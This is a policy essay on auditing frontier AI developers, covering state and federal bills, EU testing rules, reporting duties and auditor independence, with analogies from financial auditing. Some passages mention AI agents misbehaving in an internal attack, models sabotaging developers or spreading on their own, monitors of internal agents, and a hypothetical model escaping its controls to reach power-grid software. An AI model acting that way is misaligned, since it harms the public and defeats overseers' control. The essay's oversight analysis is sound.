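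The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that each higher tier carries the duties of the tiers below, so the largest companies would have both. The spending test would cover some companies that the state laws do not. For example, a startup that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion over three years would need a compliance audit, although it is too small to count as a large developer in Illinois. A laboratory with no revenue would be exempt however much it spent, because a company has to meet both the revenue and spending tests.

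The compliance audit copies Illinois's almost word for word, but there are two important differences. The auditor's right of access expressly includes staff and systems, and the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its framework, while Illinois's audit also covers the transparency reports and the ban on misleading statements. The bill partly makes up for this narrower scope by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make it harder for developers to comply by promising very little.

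The IVO would have a much bigger job. It would assess the models a developer uses internally as well as those it sells, and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond, and the IVO would then have a week to give a signed opinion on whether that response was enough. A developer could still refuse to show the IVO a log, but the IVO's report would have to describe that refusal and any other material limit on its access.

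The IVO has to apply a strange standard, under which mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. With invented numbers, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and able to cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.5%. An IVO should therefore pass the model if it estimates that chance at 0.4% and fail it at 0.6%, but no existing test can distinguish between those two figures.

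The formula also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the expected benefits were $500 billion, a model with almost a 5% chance of causing the same catastrophe would pass. The developer would usually be the best source of figures on the benefits, but it has a strong incentive to overestimate them.

Trahan has been rewriting the bill. The July version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on audits, and her office's summary named Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the clause targeted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that an outline she released on November 19 would preserve state laws that are more protective, so Illinois could keep its audit if the federal one were weaker.

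The revised bill would also require developers to disclose more about recursive self-improvement, where AI does much of the work of building its successors, and to let auditors check it, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The full text of the revision had not appeared by the end of November, so it is still unclear what an auditor would check. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. If Congress passes neither version before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce the bill again.

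### Outside testers in Europe

A developer that signs the EU's code of practice agrees to have independent external evaluators examine a new model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It doesn't agree to a general outside audit of the company. The developer can skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, developers might use this second exception fairly often.

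The code is more specific than the American laws about what testers need. They should be able to test a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, if one exists, because safeguards can hide an ability that a thief or a persistent user could still reach. Where the testing method requires it, they should see the model's internal calculations as well as its answers. They should also have enough computing power and engineering help, and background information such as earlier test results. Under the code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. That is about a quarter of the usual time between major releases.

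These testers would probably catch the weak biological filter in the earlier example, because they would attack it themselves. They would be less likely to notice that the company had skipped a test it promised, since nobody has asked them to compare the company's records with its framework. An Illinois auditor would be more likely to notice the skipped test and less likely to catch the weak filter. A developer that sells in both places will eventually have both the testers and the auditor, but no rule requires them to share their findings with each other.

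### How much the auditor takes on trust

Two auditors can answer the same question and deserve very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels rise as the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's claims.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the result covers | Is it possible now? |
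|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes; it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
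| AAL-4 | No assumption that the company is honest | As AAL-3, and rules out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art.

The assurance level could affect how auditors check a developer's claim that no model has left its test network since January. At AAL-1, they might test the network as it is today and read logs the company selected. At AAL-2, they might choose the logs themselves and interview the engineers separately. At AAL-4, they would have to rule out that somebody edited the logs before the audit, or that the company has another computing cluster it never mentioned. That is very hard when the company owns the machines that hold the evidence. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research into how to do it.

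METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 seems close to AAL-1. OpenAI let METR test the model before release and read its reasoning, and answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours and 17 minutes. It concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, spreading on its own or sabotaging its developer. That conclusion rested partly on OpenAI's answers, which METR could not independently confirm. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve what METR published.

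A year later, METR and Redwood Research went deeper into the company's records when they reviewed the Hugging Face attack. In the agents' transcripts, they found a motive that no test of the finished product could have revealed. But OpenAI had limited them to the events of one week in July, and an auditor with the freedom that AAL-2 implies would have traced the events back to May. The reviewers' account of that week can be entirely right and still not explain why nobody stopped the agents in June.

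The attack also illustrates what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an assessor examines one part of a company and draws conclusions about the whole. An audit of the product on sale would have missed both models involved, since neither was running in a form customers could use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models. Their list of risks is also wider than that of the state laws, and includes theft of user data and harms that emerge from mass use, such as addiction.

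Deeper access makes a leak more damaging, so they suggest ways to limit what each auditor could reveal. A few members of the audit team could see the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, while their colleagues worked from the conclusions. Or an AI system could analyse files that the company won't share with any outsider, and pass on only the answer. This method would suit the 141,006 test runs well, but somebody would then have to audit the AI system, especially if it is the developer's model reading records of its own misbehaviour.

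### Auditing without settled standards

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objects that auditors would have to make subjective judgements because the field has no settled standards. Matt Schruers, who leads another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, made a similar point at a panel in December 2026. He said lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

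Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for planning an audit, gathering evidence and documenting it, but none specifies how many attempts to break a safeguard are enough, so two competent auditors could disagree about the same filter. ISO has a standard for managing AI, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under it. The certification covers whether a company has orderly procedures, and it didn't prevent the break-ins of 2026.

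The objection is much weaker against a compliance audit, because the company sets the standard itself. If it promised to test 1,000 requests, the auditor can count them. The auditor still has to use judgement where the framework uses words such as "appropriate" or the Act uses "substantially". The company could replace the vague words in its framework with precise ones, but it can't change the Act.

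On adequacy, Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that the law should set one public standard and let competing organisations improve how they test for it, so that today's tests aren't fixed in statute. The government could withdraw the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. This doesn't fully answer TechNet, because the fixed standard would be the comparison of benefits and catastrophic risk, which is the part nobody can measure well. Catastrophes are also too rare to show which verifiers were right.

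Brundage and colleagues would limit arbitrary judgements by having auditors follow a standardised process, make their tests reproducible where they can, and give the company a chance to correct factual errors. Auditors would still choose their own measures, because the company could otherwise choose ones it passes.

The history of company auditing suggests that waiting for standards would be a mistake. Congress made audited accounts part of US securities law in 1933 and 1934, but American accountants didn't adopt their first formal set of generally accepted auditing standards until the late 1940s. One reason they adopted them was a scandal at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company that collapsed in 1938. Its books included about $19 million in assets that didn't exist, some of them drugs in warehouses its auditors had never visited. The auditors had largely followed the normal practice of the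 time, which didn't require them to inspect the stock. The profession changed that practice in 1939.

AI auditors will probably learn in the same way, and some early audits will miss things that later seem obvious. Until the standards exist, an adequacy assessment is a reasoned opinion, and auditors should present it as one, along with the evidence and the assurance level.

### When the system changes after the audit

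A correct finding can go out of date before anyone reads it. An auditor might establish in March that a developer's monitor covers 99% of the sessions in which AI agents work inside the company. In April the company introduces a new coding tool without connecting it to the monitor, and by June the tool accounts for 30% of sessions, so coverage has fallen to about 69%. The published report still gives 99%, although the model is the same and the monitor works as the auditor described.

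Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse automatically if those conditions change. In the example, the auditor could write that the finding holds only while the monitor covers at least 95% of sessions, and it would then have expired in the spring. Like Gomez and colleagues, they would check fast-changing things more often than slow ones. They would add a review after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to track the parts that change every day.

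The Illinois Act requires an annual audit, but it doesn't require anyone to withdraw or update a report that is no longer true. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to issue a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment after an incident or a substantial change to a model. But the seven days start only when the IVO makes that determination. The bill requires the developer to give the IVO information on request, but it contains no general duty to tell the IVO about things it doesn't know to ask about, such as a new coding tool. The department could add such a duty by regulation.

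A company can also make itself look better than usual when it knows it will be checked. In 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers used short-term transactions to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet just before the end of a quarter, and took it back a few days later. The quarterly figure investors saw had been accurate for a few days at most. A developer that knows when its auditors are coming could assign extra staff to read alerts during the two weeks of the visit, or postpone a risky experiment until the auditors have left. Auditors can catch this by taking measurements on days the company doesn't choose, but only if they keep their access between visits.

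## Who receives the auditor's findings

An audit finding is of little use unless it reaches someone who can act on it. Suppose in 2028 an auditor hired under Illinois's SB 315 finds that a developer's staff used a new model for three weeks before the monitoring promised in the company's framework was working. The auditor's report describes the gap, names the monitoring tool and lists the kinds of commands it missed.

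### One report in Illinois

The auditor owes this report to the developer and to nobody else. The Act published by the Illinois General Assembly then gives the developer three duties:

- Keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model remains in use, plus five years.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.
- Within the same 30 days, send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general.

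The developer makes the redactions, under the same rules as for its other published documents. It could reasonably cut the name of the tool and the list of missed commands, because an attacker could use them. It might also cut the length of the gap and call that a security matter. The auditor has no right to approve the cuts or to see the redacted version before the developer publishes it. The developer also writes the summary, which could truthfully report "substantial compliance, with one deviation in the introduction of monitoring".

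Both state offices can ask for access to the report, but only "with redactions", so they would normally get the document they already have. They have a little room to argue for fewer redactions, because the publication clause allows "appropriate" redactions, while the access clause refers to the Act's general rule, which allows only necessary ones. To read the redacted text, the attorney general would probably have to open an investigation or go to court. The Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, but it does not give officials a right to ask for one.

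Some published summaries describe this rule incorrectly. National Law Review (2026) says that both offices receive full reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that the developer provides "the audit report" to them and does not mention redactions. METR describes the rule correctly.

The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The 30 days begin when the developer receives the report, so a company that disputes a draft for six months can delay publication by six months. The Act also does not require anyone to show the report to the board. Directors must receive complaints from safety staff every quarter, but they could first learn of the auditor's findings from the company's website.

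### Recipients under the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would give the government more of the auditor's findings. This table is based on the bill's July 2026 U.S. House text, which Trahan has since been rewriting.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | Developer | Developer | Developer and Commerce Department at the same time |
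| Public | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| Government's access to the full text | No right to it | Commerce apparently receives it | Commerce and the US attorney general can demand it, with the supporting material |
| Way to challenge a redaction | None | None in the bill | Federal and participating state officials can ask Commerce to review it |

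It is unclear whether officials would see the unredacted compliance audit, because two clauses conflict. One gives them access only to a redacted version, while the other requires the developer to send Commerce an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The revised bill should specify which clause applies.

Under the Illinois rule, managers read the findings first and have up to a month to prepare an account of them. With simultaneous delivery, an IVO's report would reach the regulator before managers could press the IVO to soften it. Any factual mistake in the report would reach the regulator too, but an IVO could reduce that risk by letting the developer check the facts in a draft that omits the conclusions.

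Commerce's right to review redactions fills a gap in all the state laws. An official could compare the two versions, notice that the developer had cut the three weeks, and decide that no attacker would learn anything from the number. The bill gives Commerce 30 days to decide but doesn't specify what happens if the developer refuses to restore the text.

### A verdict or a fuller account

An auditor can give a verdict, an explanation or both. For most of the twentieth century, the auditor's report on a company's accounts was a few standard paragraphs, and readers mainly checked whether the auditor had approved the accounts. A verdict like this is easy to compare and hard for the company to misrepresent. It also gives the auditor some power before publication, because most companies would rather correct their accounts than publish them with an auditor's objection.

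But under a pure pass-or-fail opinion, a company that barely passes gets the same few paragraphs as one that passes easily. In the Illinois example, the opinion would probably be a pass, since three weeks without monitoring might still count as substantial compliance. Illinois avoids this problem by also requiring the auditor to describe material deviations.

Britain and the United States have required company auditors to add explanations to their verdicts. For financial years starting from October 2012, Britain required auditors of large listed companies to describe the main risks of error in the accounts and how they had dealt with them. In 2019, the United States began requiring auditors to report "critical audit matters". These are matters that the auditor discussed with the audit committee, that relate to material items in the accounts, and that called for especially challenging, subjective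 or complex judgement. An example would be the value of a patent on a drug still in trials. Most American reports contain only one or two such matters.

Investors seem to have learned very little from either. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Adopting an Expanded Auditor's Report in the United Kingdom*, studied trading around the release of the longer reports. If the reports contained news, share prices or trading volumes should have moved more than they did under the old format. The researchers found no significant change in trading, audit fees or audit quality. Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023), in *Why Are Expanded Audit Reports Not Informative to Investors?*, found that companies had already disclosed most of the risks that auditors described, for example in earlier annual reports or results announcements.

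The reform may instead have worked by changing how managers report. *Impact of Auditor Report Changes on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Costs* (Reid, Carcello and colleagues, 2019) found signs that British companies manipulated their earnings less once the longer reports began. This conflicts with the result from Gutierrez and colleagues, but both can be defended because the quality of accounts is hard to measure. *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters* (Burke, Hoitash and colleagues, 2023) found that American investors didn't react much, but that managers rewrote the notes to the accounts that the auditor's report referred to. A manager who knows the auditor will discuss a subject has a reason to explain it properly first.

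The content of the explanation matters too. In March 2017 KPMG approved the accounts of the construction company Carillion and listed contract revenue among the main risks. Four months later Carillion wrote £845 million off the value of its contracts. KPMG had told investors that this revenue was a risk, but not whether it thought the figures were optimistic. In its report on Rolls-Royce's 2013 accounts, KPMG had graded some of the company's estimates and called one mildly optimistic. The rules didn't require grades, and few auditors have given them.

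An AI auditor's explanation should be more useful to its readers than company auditors' explanations were to investors, who already knew most of what those contained. Almost nobody outside a developer knows how its internal monitoring performs. To be useful, though, the explanation would have to include the result. For example, "the monitor missed 40 of the 1,000 sessions we checked" gives readers a figure they can compare with next year's. An explanation that said only "We considered the monitoring of internal agents to be a significant risk" would be the AI equivalent of the Carillion report.

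### How section 10A works

Publication is too slow for some findings, and a redacted report can omit the most serious ones. An *escalation duty* requires the auditor to report a serious finding to higher levels of the company, and outside it if necessary, regardless of the client's wishes. The American version is section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995.

Suppose an auditor finds payments to a "consultant" who turns out to be the brother of a foreign minister. The section then requires these steps:

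1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act has probably occurred and what it does to the accounts.
2. The auditor tells the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable, and makes sure the audit committee knows too, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
3. If the effect on the accounts is material, the company hasn't taken proper remedial action, and the auditor expects to have to resign or change its opinion as a result, the auditor reports formally to the full board.
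4. The board has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. Resigning doesn't remove this duty.

An auditor who reports to the board on a Monday therefore knows that the SEC will be told by Wednesday. The auditor is also protected from private lawsuits over the report's contents.

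Auditors have rarely reached the last steps of section 10A. The Government Accountability Office's 2003 *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* counted 29 reports to the SEC between 1996 and May 2003, about four a year, when more than 10,000 companies filed accounts. The same office had found that between January 1997 and June 2002, 845 companies announced corrections to their accounts because of irregularities. Many of those were mistakes rather than crimes, but the corrections still far outnumber the reports. Neither the Enron nor the WorldCom fraud came to light through section 10A.

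The low number could mean that the section works, because a company can stop the escalation by fixing the problem, and a credible threat seldom has to be carried out. It could also mean that auditors avoid concluding that the conditions for step three are met. Each of the three conditions depends on the auditor's judgement, and an auditor who finds that all three hold will usually lose the client. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, because no report results whether the company fixed a fraud or the auditor overlooked it.

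### BCCI and the Bingham report

Britain's duty for bank auditors has a lower threshold and arose from the failure of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). BCCI operated in about 70 countries and hid huge losses with fictitious loans and unrecorded deposits. Regulators closed it on July 5, 1991. At the time, British law allowed a bank's auditor to share concerns with the Bank of England, which supervised banks, without breaching client confidentiality, but did not require the auditor to do so.

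Lord Justice Bingham's government-commissioned *Inquiry into the Supervision of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International* (1992) recommended turning this right into a duty. Regulations did so in 1994, requiring auditors to tell the supervisor about anything they had reasonable cause to believe was likely to be materially significant to whether the bank should keep its licence. A 1995 EU directive required similar reporting by auditors of financial firms.

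A duty to report makes the auditor's position easier in one respect, because the auditor can tell the client that reporting is mandatory. If reporting were optional, the client could blame the auditor for choosing to harm it.

But the auditor's silence was only part of what went wrong at BCCI. Price Waterhouse, its auditor, gave the Bank of England evidence of false transactions in the spring of 1990. The Bank didn't commission a full investigation until March 1991, and it acted only after Price Waterhouse delivered the results that June. Bingham criticized the Bank for being slow to pursue the warnings it had. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners were later slow to pursue their own findings.

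### What Wirecard showed about the EU duty

EU Regulation 537/2014 has applied since June 2016 to the auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. It contains two separate duties:

| | Article 7 | Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Reasonable grounds to suspect irregularities, including fraud | Information that may point to a material breach of the rules on the company's licence or activities, a material threat to its survival, or a refused, adverse or qualified audit opinion |
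| Who hears first | The company, which the auditor invites to investigate | The company's supervisor |
| When an authority hears | If the company doesn't investigate | Promptly |

An auditor who reports in good faith to the authorities does not breach its duty of confidence to the client.

Four years later, in June 2020, the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist, and it filed for insolvency within days. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade.

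In 2016 a whistleblower told EY of suspected fraud connected to a company Wirecard bought in India. EY's fraud specialists began to investigate, but Wirecard's managers ended the inquiry in 2018 before it was complete. EY still approved the 2017 accounts. The episode shows a weakness in Article 7, which requires the auditor to go to the authorities if the client "does not investigate". If a client opens an investigation, controls it and then shuts it down, the auditor can tell itself that the condition was never met.

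The larger problem was that EY didn't know the cash was missing. For several years it relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly whether the money was there, and a duty to report findings can't make up for skipping that kind of check.

A warning might also have gone to an unreceptive regulator. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, treated Wirecard's parent company as a technology business and supervised only its banking subsidiary. When the Financial Times reported evidence of fraud in 2019, BaFin temporarily banned bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

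### Who must warn the government about an AI model

The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours if it determines that a model's risks are not acceptably controlled, in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

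Unlike section 10A, the bill doesn't require the IVO to give management and the board a chance to act first. That makes sense for a danger that could spread over a weekend. Suppose an IVO establishes on a Monday that an internal model has escaped its controls and gained access to software that runs a power grid. The IVO must tell the secretary by Thursday, and can tell the developer straight away.

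However, the duty applies only to IVOs, so the auditor who checks a smaller developer's compliance has no duty to refer anything. The 72 hours begin when the IVO makes its determination, so an IVO that is reluctant to report has a reason to keep studying the problem. A duty that began when the IVO had reasonable cause to believe, as in the British test, would be harder to put off. An IVO that failed in its duty could lose its licence, but people hurt by the model could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

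The bill also defines "imminent" narrowly, as "present or impending", which probably excludes a biological safeguard that is failing but that nobody has yet exploited. The IVO would report that fault to Commerce in its next assessment, but the emergency power would not apply. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such faults before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill requires Commerce to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules could provide some of what Fathom wants.

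Illinois's SB 315 does not require the auditor to escalate its findings. It may make a voluntary warning harder, because the developer can impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor and the Act makes no exception for danger to the public. The Act's whistleblower protections cover the developer's safety staff, but probably not the auditor's. A finding could still reach the state indirectly, because the developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once the auditor tells it about something that meets the definition. But the power-grid case would probably not qualify until somebody got hurt, unless the model had deceived the company to get out.

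The White House Accord has auditors report to a board committee but would not require them to tell anyone else, even if the directors read about the power grid and did nothing. These rules resemble the early steps of section 10A without the last ones. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and a law could add the missing duty to report further. Until then, a company could put that duty in the contract it signs with its auditor by the end of December.

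### Whether clients would hide more

The usual objection to escalation duties is that people stop talking to an auditor who may have to report what they say. An engineer might casually mention that a monitor keeps failing, but not if the remark could reach the Commerce Department in three days. The auditor and everyone who depends on the audit would then know less.

A hypothetical example shows how much less frank a developer could become with its auditor before a reporting duty did more harm than good. Suppose a developer has ten serious faults. It shows eight of them to an auditor who can't report, and the auditor persuades it to fix 60% of those, or 4.8 on average. If the auditor has a duty to report, the developer fixes 90% of the faults the auditor learns about. The duty then helps if the developer shows six faults, because it fixes 5.4, but does harm if it shows only five, because it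 fixes 4.5. In this example, the duty is worth having as long as it reduces the number of faults the auditor learns about by less than a third.

Nobody knows the figures for AI, but they must depend on how the auditor gets its information. An auditor who relies on conversation could lose more information than one who can search the logs. A legal right of access also helps. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that withheld records from an IVO would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The objection is stronger for voluntary audits. A company in METR's pilot might well have dropped out if METR had been obliged to report what it found.

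Wirecard's managers deceived their auditor for years even though the auditor seldom reported anything, which partly answers the worry that a duty to report makes companies less candid with auditors. A company committing fraud will hide it anyway, so the duty mainly discourages candor at honest companies with embarrassing problems. Bank auditors in Britain have had this duty since 1994, and banks still talk to them. But banks also answer directly to a supervisor that can close them, and it is hard to measure what their staff stopped mentioning.

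More honest companies would keep talking to the auditor if they had a short time to repair a fault before the auditor reported it. A developer that knows it can end the matter by fixing the monitor within, say, ten days has less reason to hide the failure. The auditor would report the fault unless it had tested a repair by the deadline. Opening an investigation, as Wirecard did, would not be enough. If the danger could cause harm within those ten days, the auditor would go to the government at once.

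## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A duty to report serious problems does little good if the auditor would rather not find them. In most industries, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. Under this arrangement, known as *auditee pays*, a strict auditor can lose the client.

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $2 million a year from one AI developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years, making the contract worth $20 million. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%, the report would cost the auditor $8 million on average. If a soft report has a 5% chance of being discovered to be soft, the resulting fines, lawsuits and lost business would have to exceed $160 million for honesty to be more profitable.

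Most remedies change one of these numbers. If a rotation rule leaves the auditor two more years with the client, a harsh report costs the auditor $1.6 million, and a penalty of $32 million is enough. If repeat checks raise the chance of exposure to 20%, the penalty needed in the original case falls from $160 million to $40 million. If a regulator assigns the auditor, a harsh report no longer affects who gets the contract.

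Brundage and colleagues warn that competing for a company's contracts can bias an auditor, consciously or not, towards results the client likes.

### Andersen's fees from Enron

Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, of which $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit in the 1990s, so it was partly checking its own work. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron. They knew its accounting was aggressive but noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they kept Enron as a client. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, had objected to how Enron accounted for some of its partnerships. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

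Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than it could gain from the client. A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. But Enron mattered much more to David Duncan, the partner who ran the audit in Houston, than to Andersen as a whole, so the firm's interest in its reputation did little to restrain him.

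It's hard to prove that the consulting fees caused the failure. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found in 2002 that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their earnings. The same year, Mark DeFond and colleagues found no link between fees for these services and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might fail. Companies that buy a lot of consulting may also differ from others in other ways, so an experiment is better evidence.

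### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's more polluting factories have had to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports to the regulator.

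Under the existing rules, auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the samples.

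The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around two cities in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
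4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the college staff also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. An auditor inventing a figure might well choose one in that range, because it shows compliance without looking too good.

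| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at the plants that weren't paying them, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest firms.

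The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower than at the others. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

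The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was slightly over. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that had reason to fear the regulator's response. An AI developer in Illinois has less to fear, since a bad audit result isn't in itself a violation.

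The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and the bonus as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Two comparisons that weren't randomised give some clues. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, and auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked became more accurate, even at plants under the old system.

The parts probably also depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. Without random assignment, auditors would still win work by being known as lenient. If the fixed fee were too low to cover the sampling, assigned auditors would have to skip some of it.

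Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They caution that the results might not last beyond two years, for instance if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

### When a rating agency changed who paid

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to charge investors for their ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. So for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

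*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, as Moody's already did, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating on average. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the payments caused the increase.

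The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The bias was modest, but it came from an agency with a valuable reputation and competent staff. The comparison doesn't show whose ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh before 1974.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends charging issuers for credit ratings. It points out that even in the 2008 crisis, lower-rated securities defaulted more often. But ratings can rank securities correctly and still all be too generous.

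Charging the users can also create bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which raters paid by investors tended to favour their clients' existing investments. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

### Remedies from company auditing

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains, and what it costs |
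|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling other services | Consulting fees that make a client more valuable | The audit fee still depends on the client, which loses the advice of people who know it well |
| Compulsory rotation | The prospect of keeping a client indefinitely | The client chooses the next auditor, who has to learn about the company from scratch |
| Choice by the board's audit committee | Executives' power to hire and dismiss the auditor | The directors may also prefer a favourable report |
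| Assignment by a regulator | The client's power to reward leniency with a contract | The regulator may choose badly or have favourites |
| Levy on the industry | The client's control over the fee | Somebody has to set the budget, and the client may still control access |

After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and had the audit committee choose the auditor. Enron already had an audit committee chaired by a former accounting professor, so qualified directors are not enough on their own. The Act also required the lead partner on an audit to change every five years. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted the whole firm to change too, but Congress didn't require it.

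The 2014 European Union regulation that set out auditors' duties to warn supervisors also requires the companies it covers to change their audit firm after ten years, although each country can allow up to 20 years if the company puts the contract out to tender. The regulation bans auditors from selling these clients certain services and caps their fees for most other services at 70% of their audit fees.

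The reform made companies change auditors but gave them little more choice. Britain applied it while still an EU member, and its competition authority found in 2019 that the four biggest firms still audited 97% of the 350 largest listed companies. A company leaving one of the four usually had three alternatives, and fewer if any of those was already its consultant. The ten-year limit was also too long to force a change at Wirecard, which EY had audited for about a decade when the fraud came out. Germany stopped allowing extensions beyond ten years in 2021.

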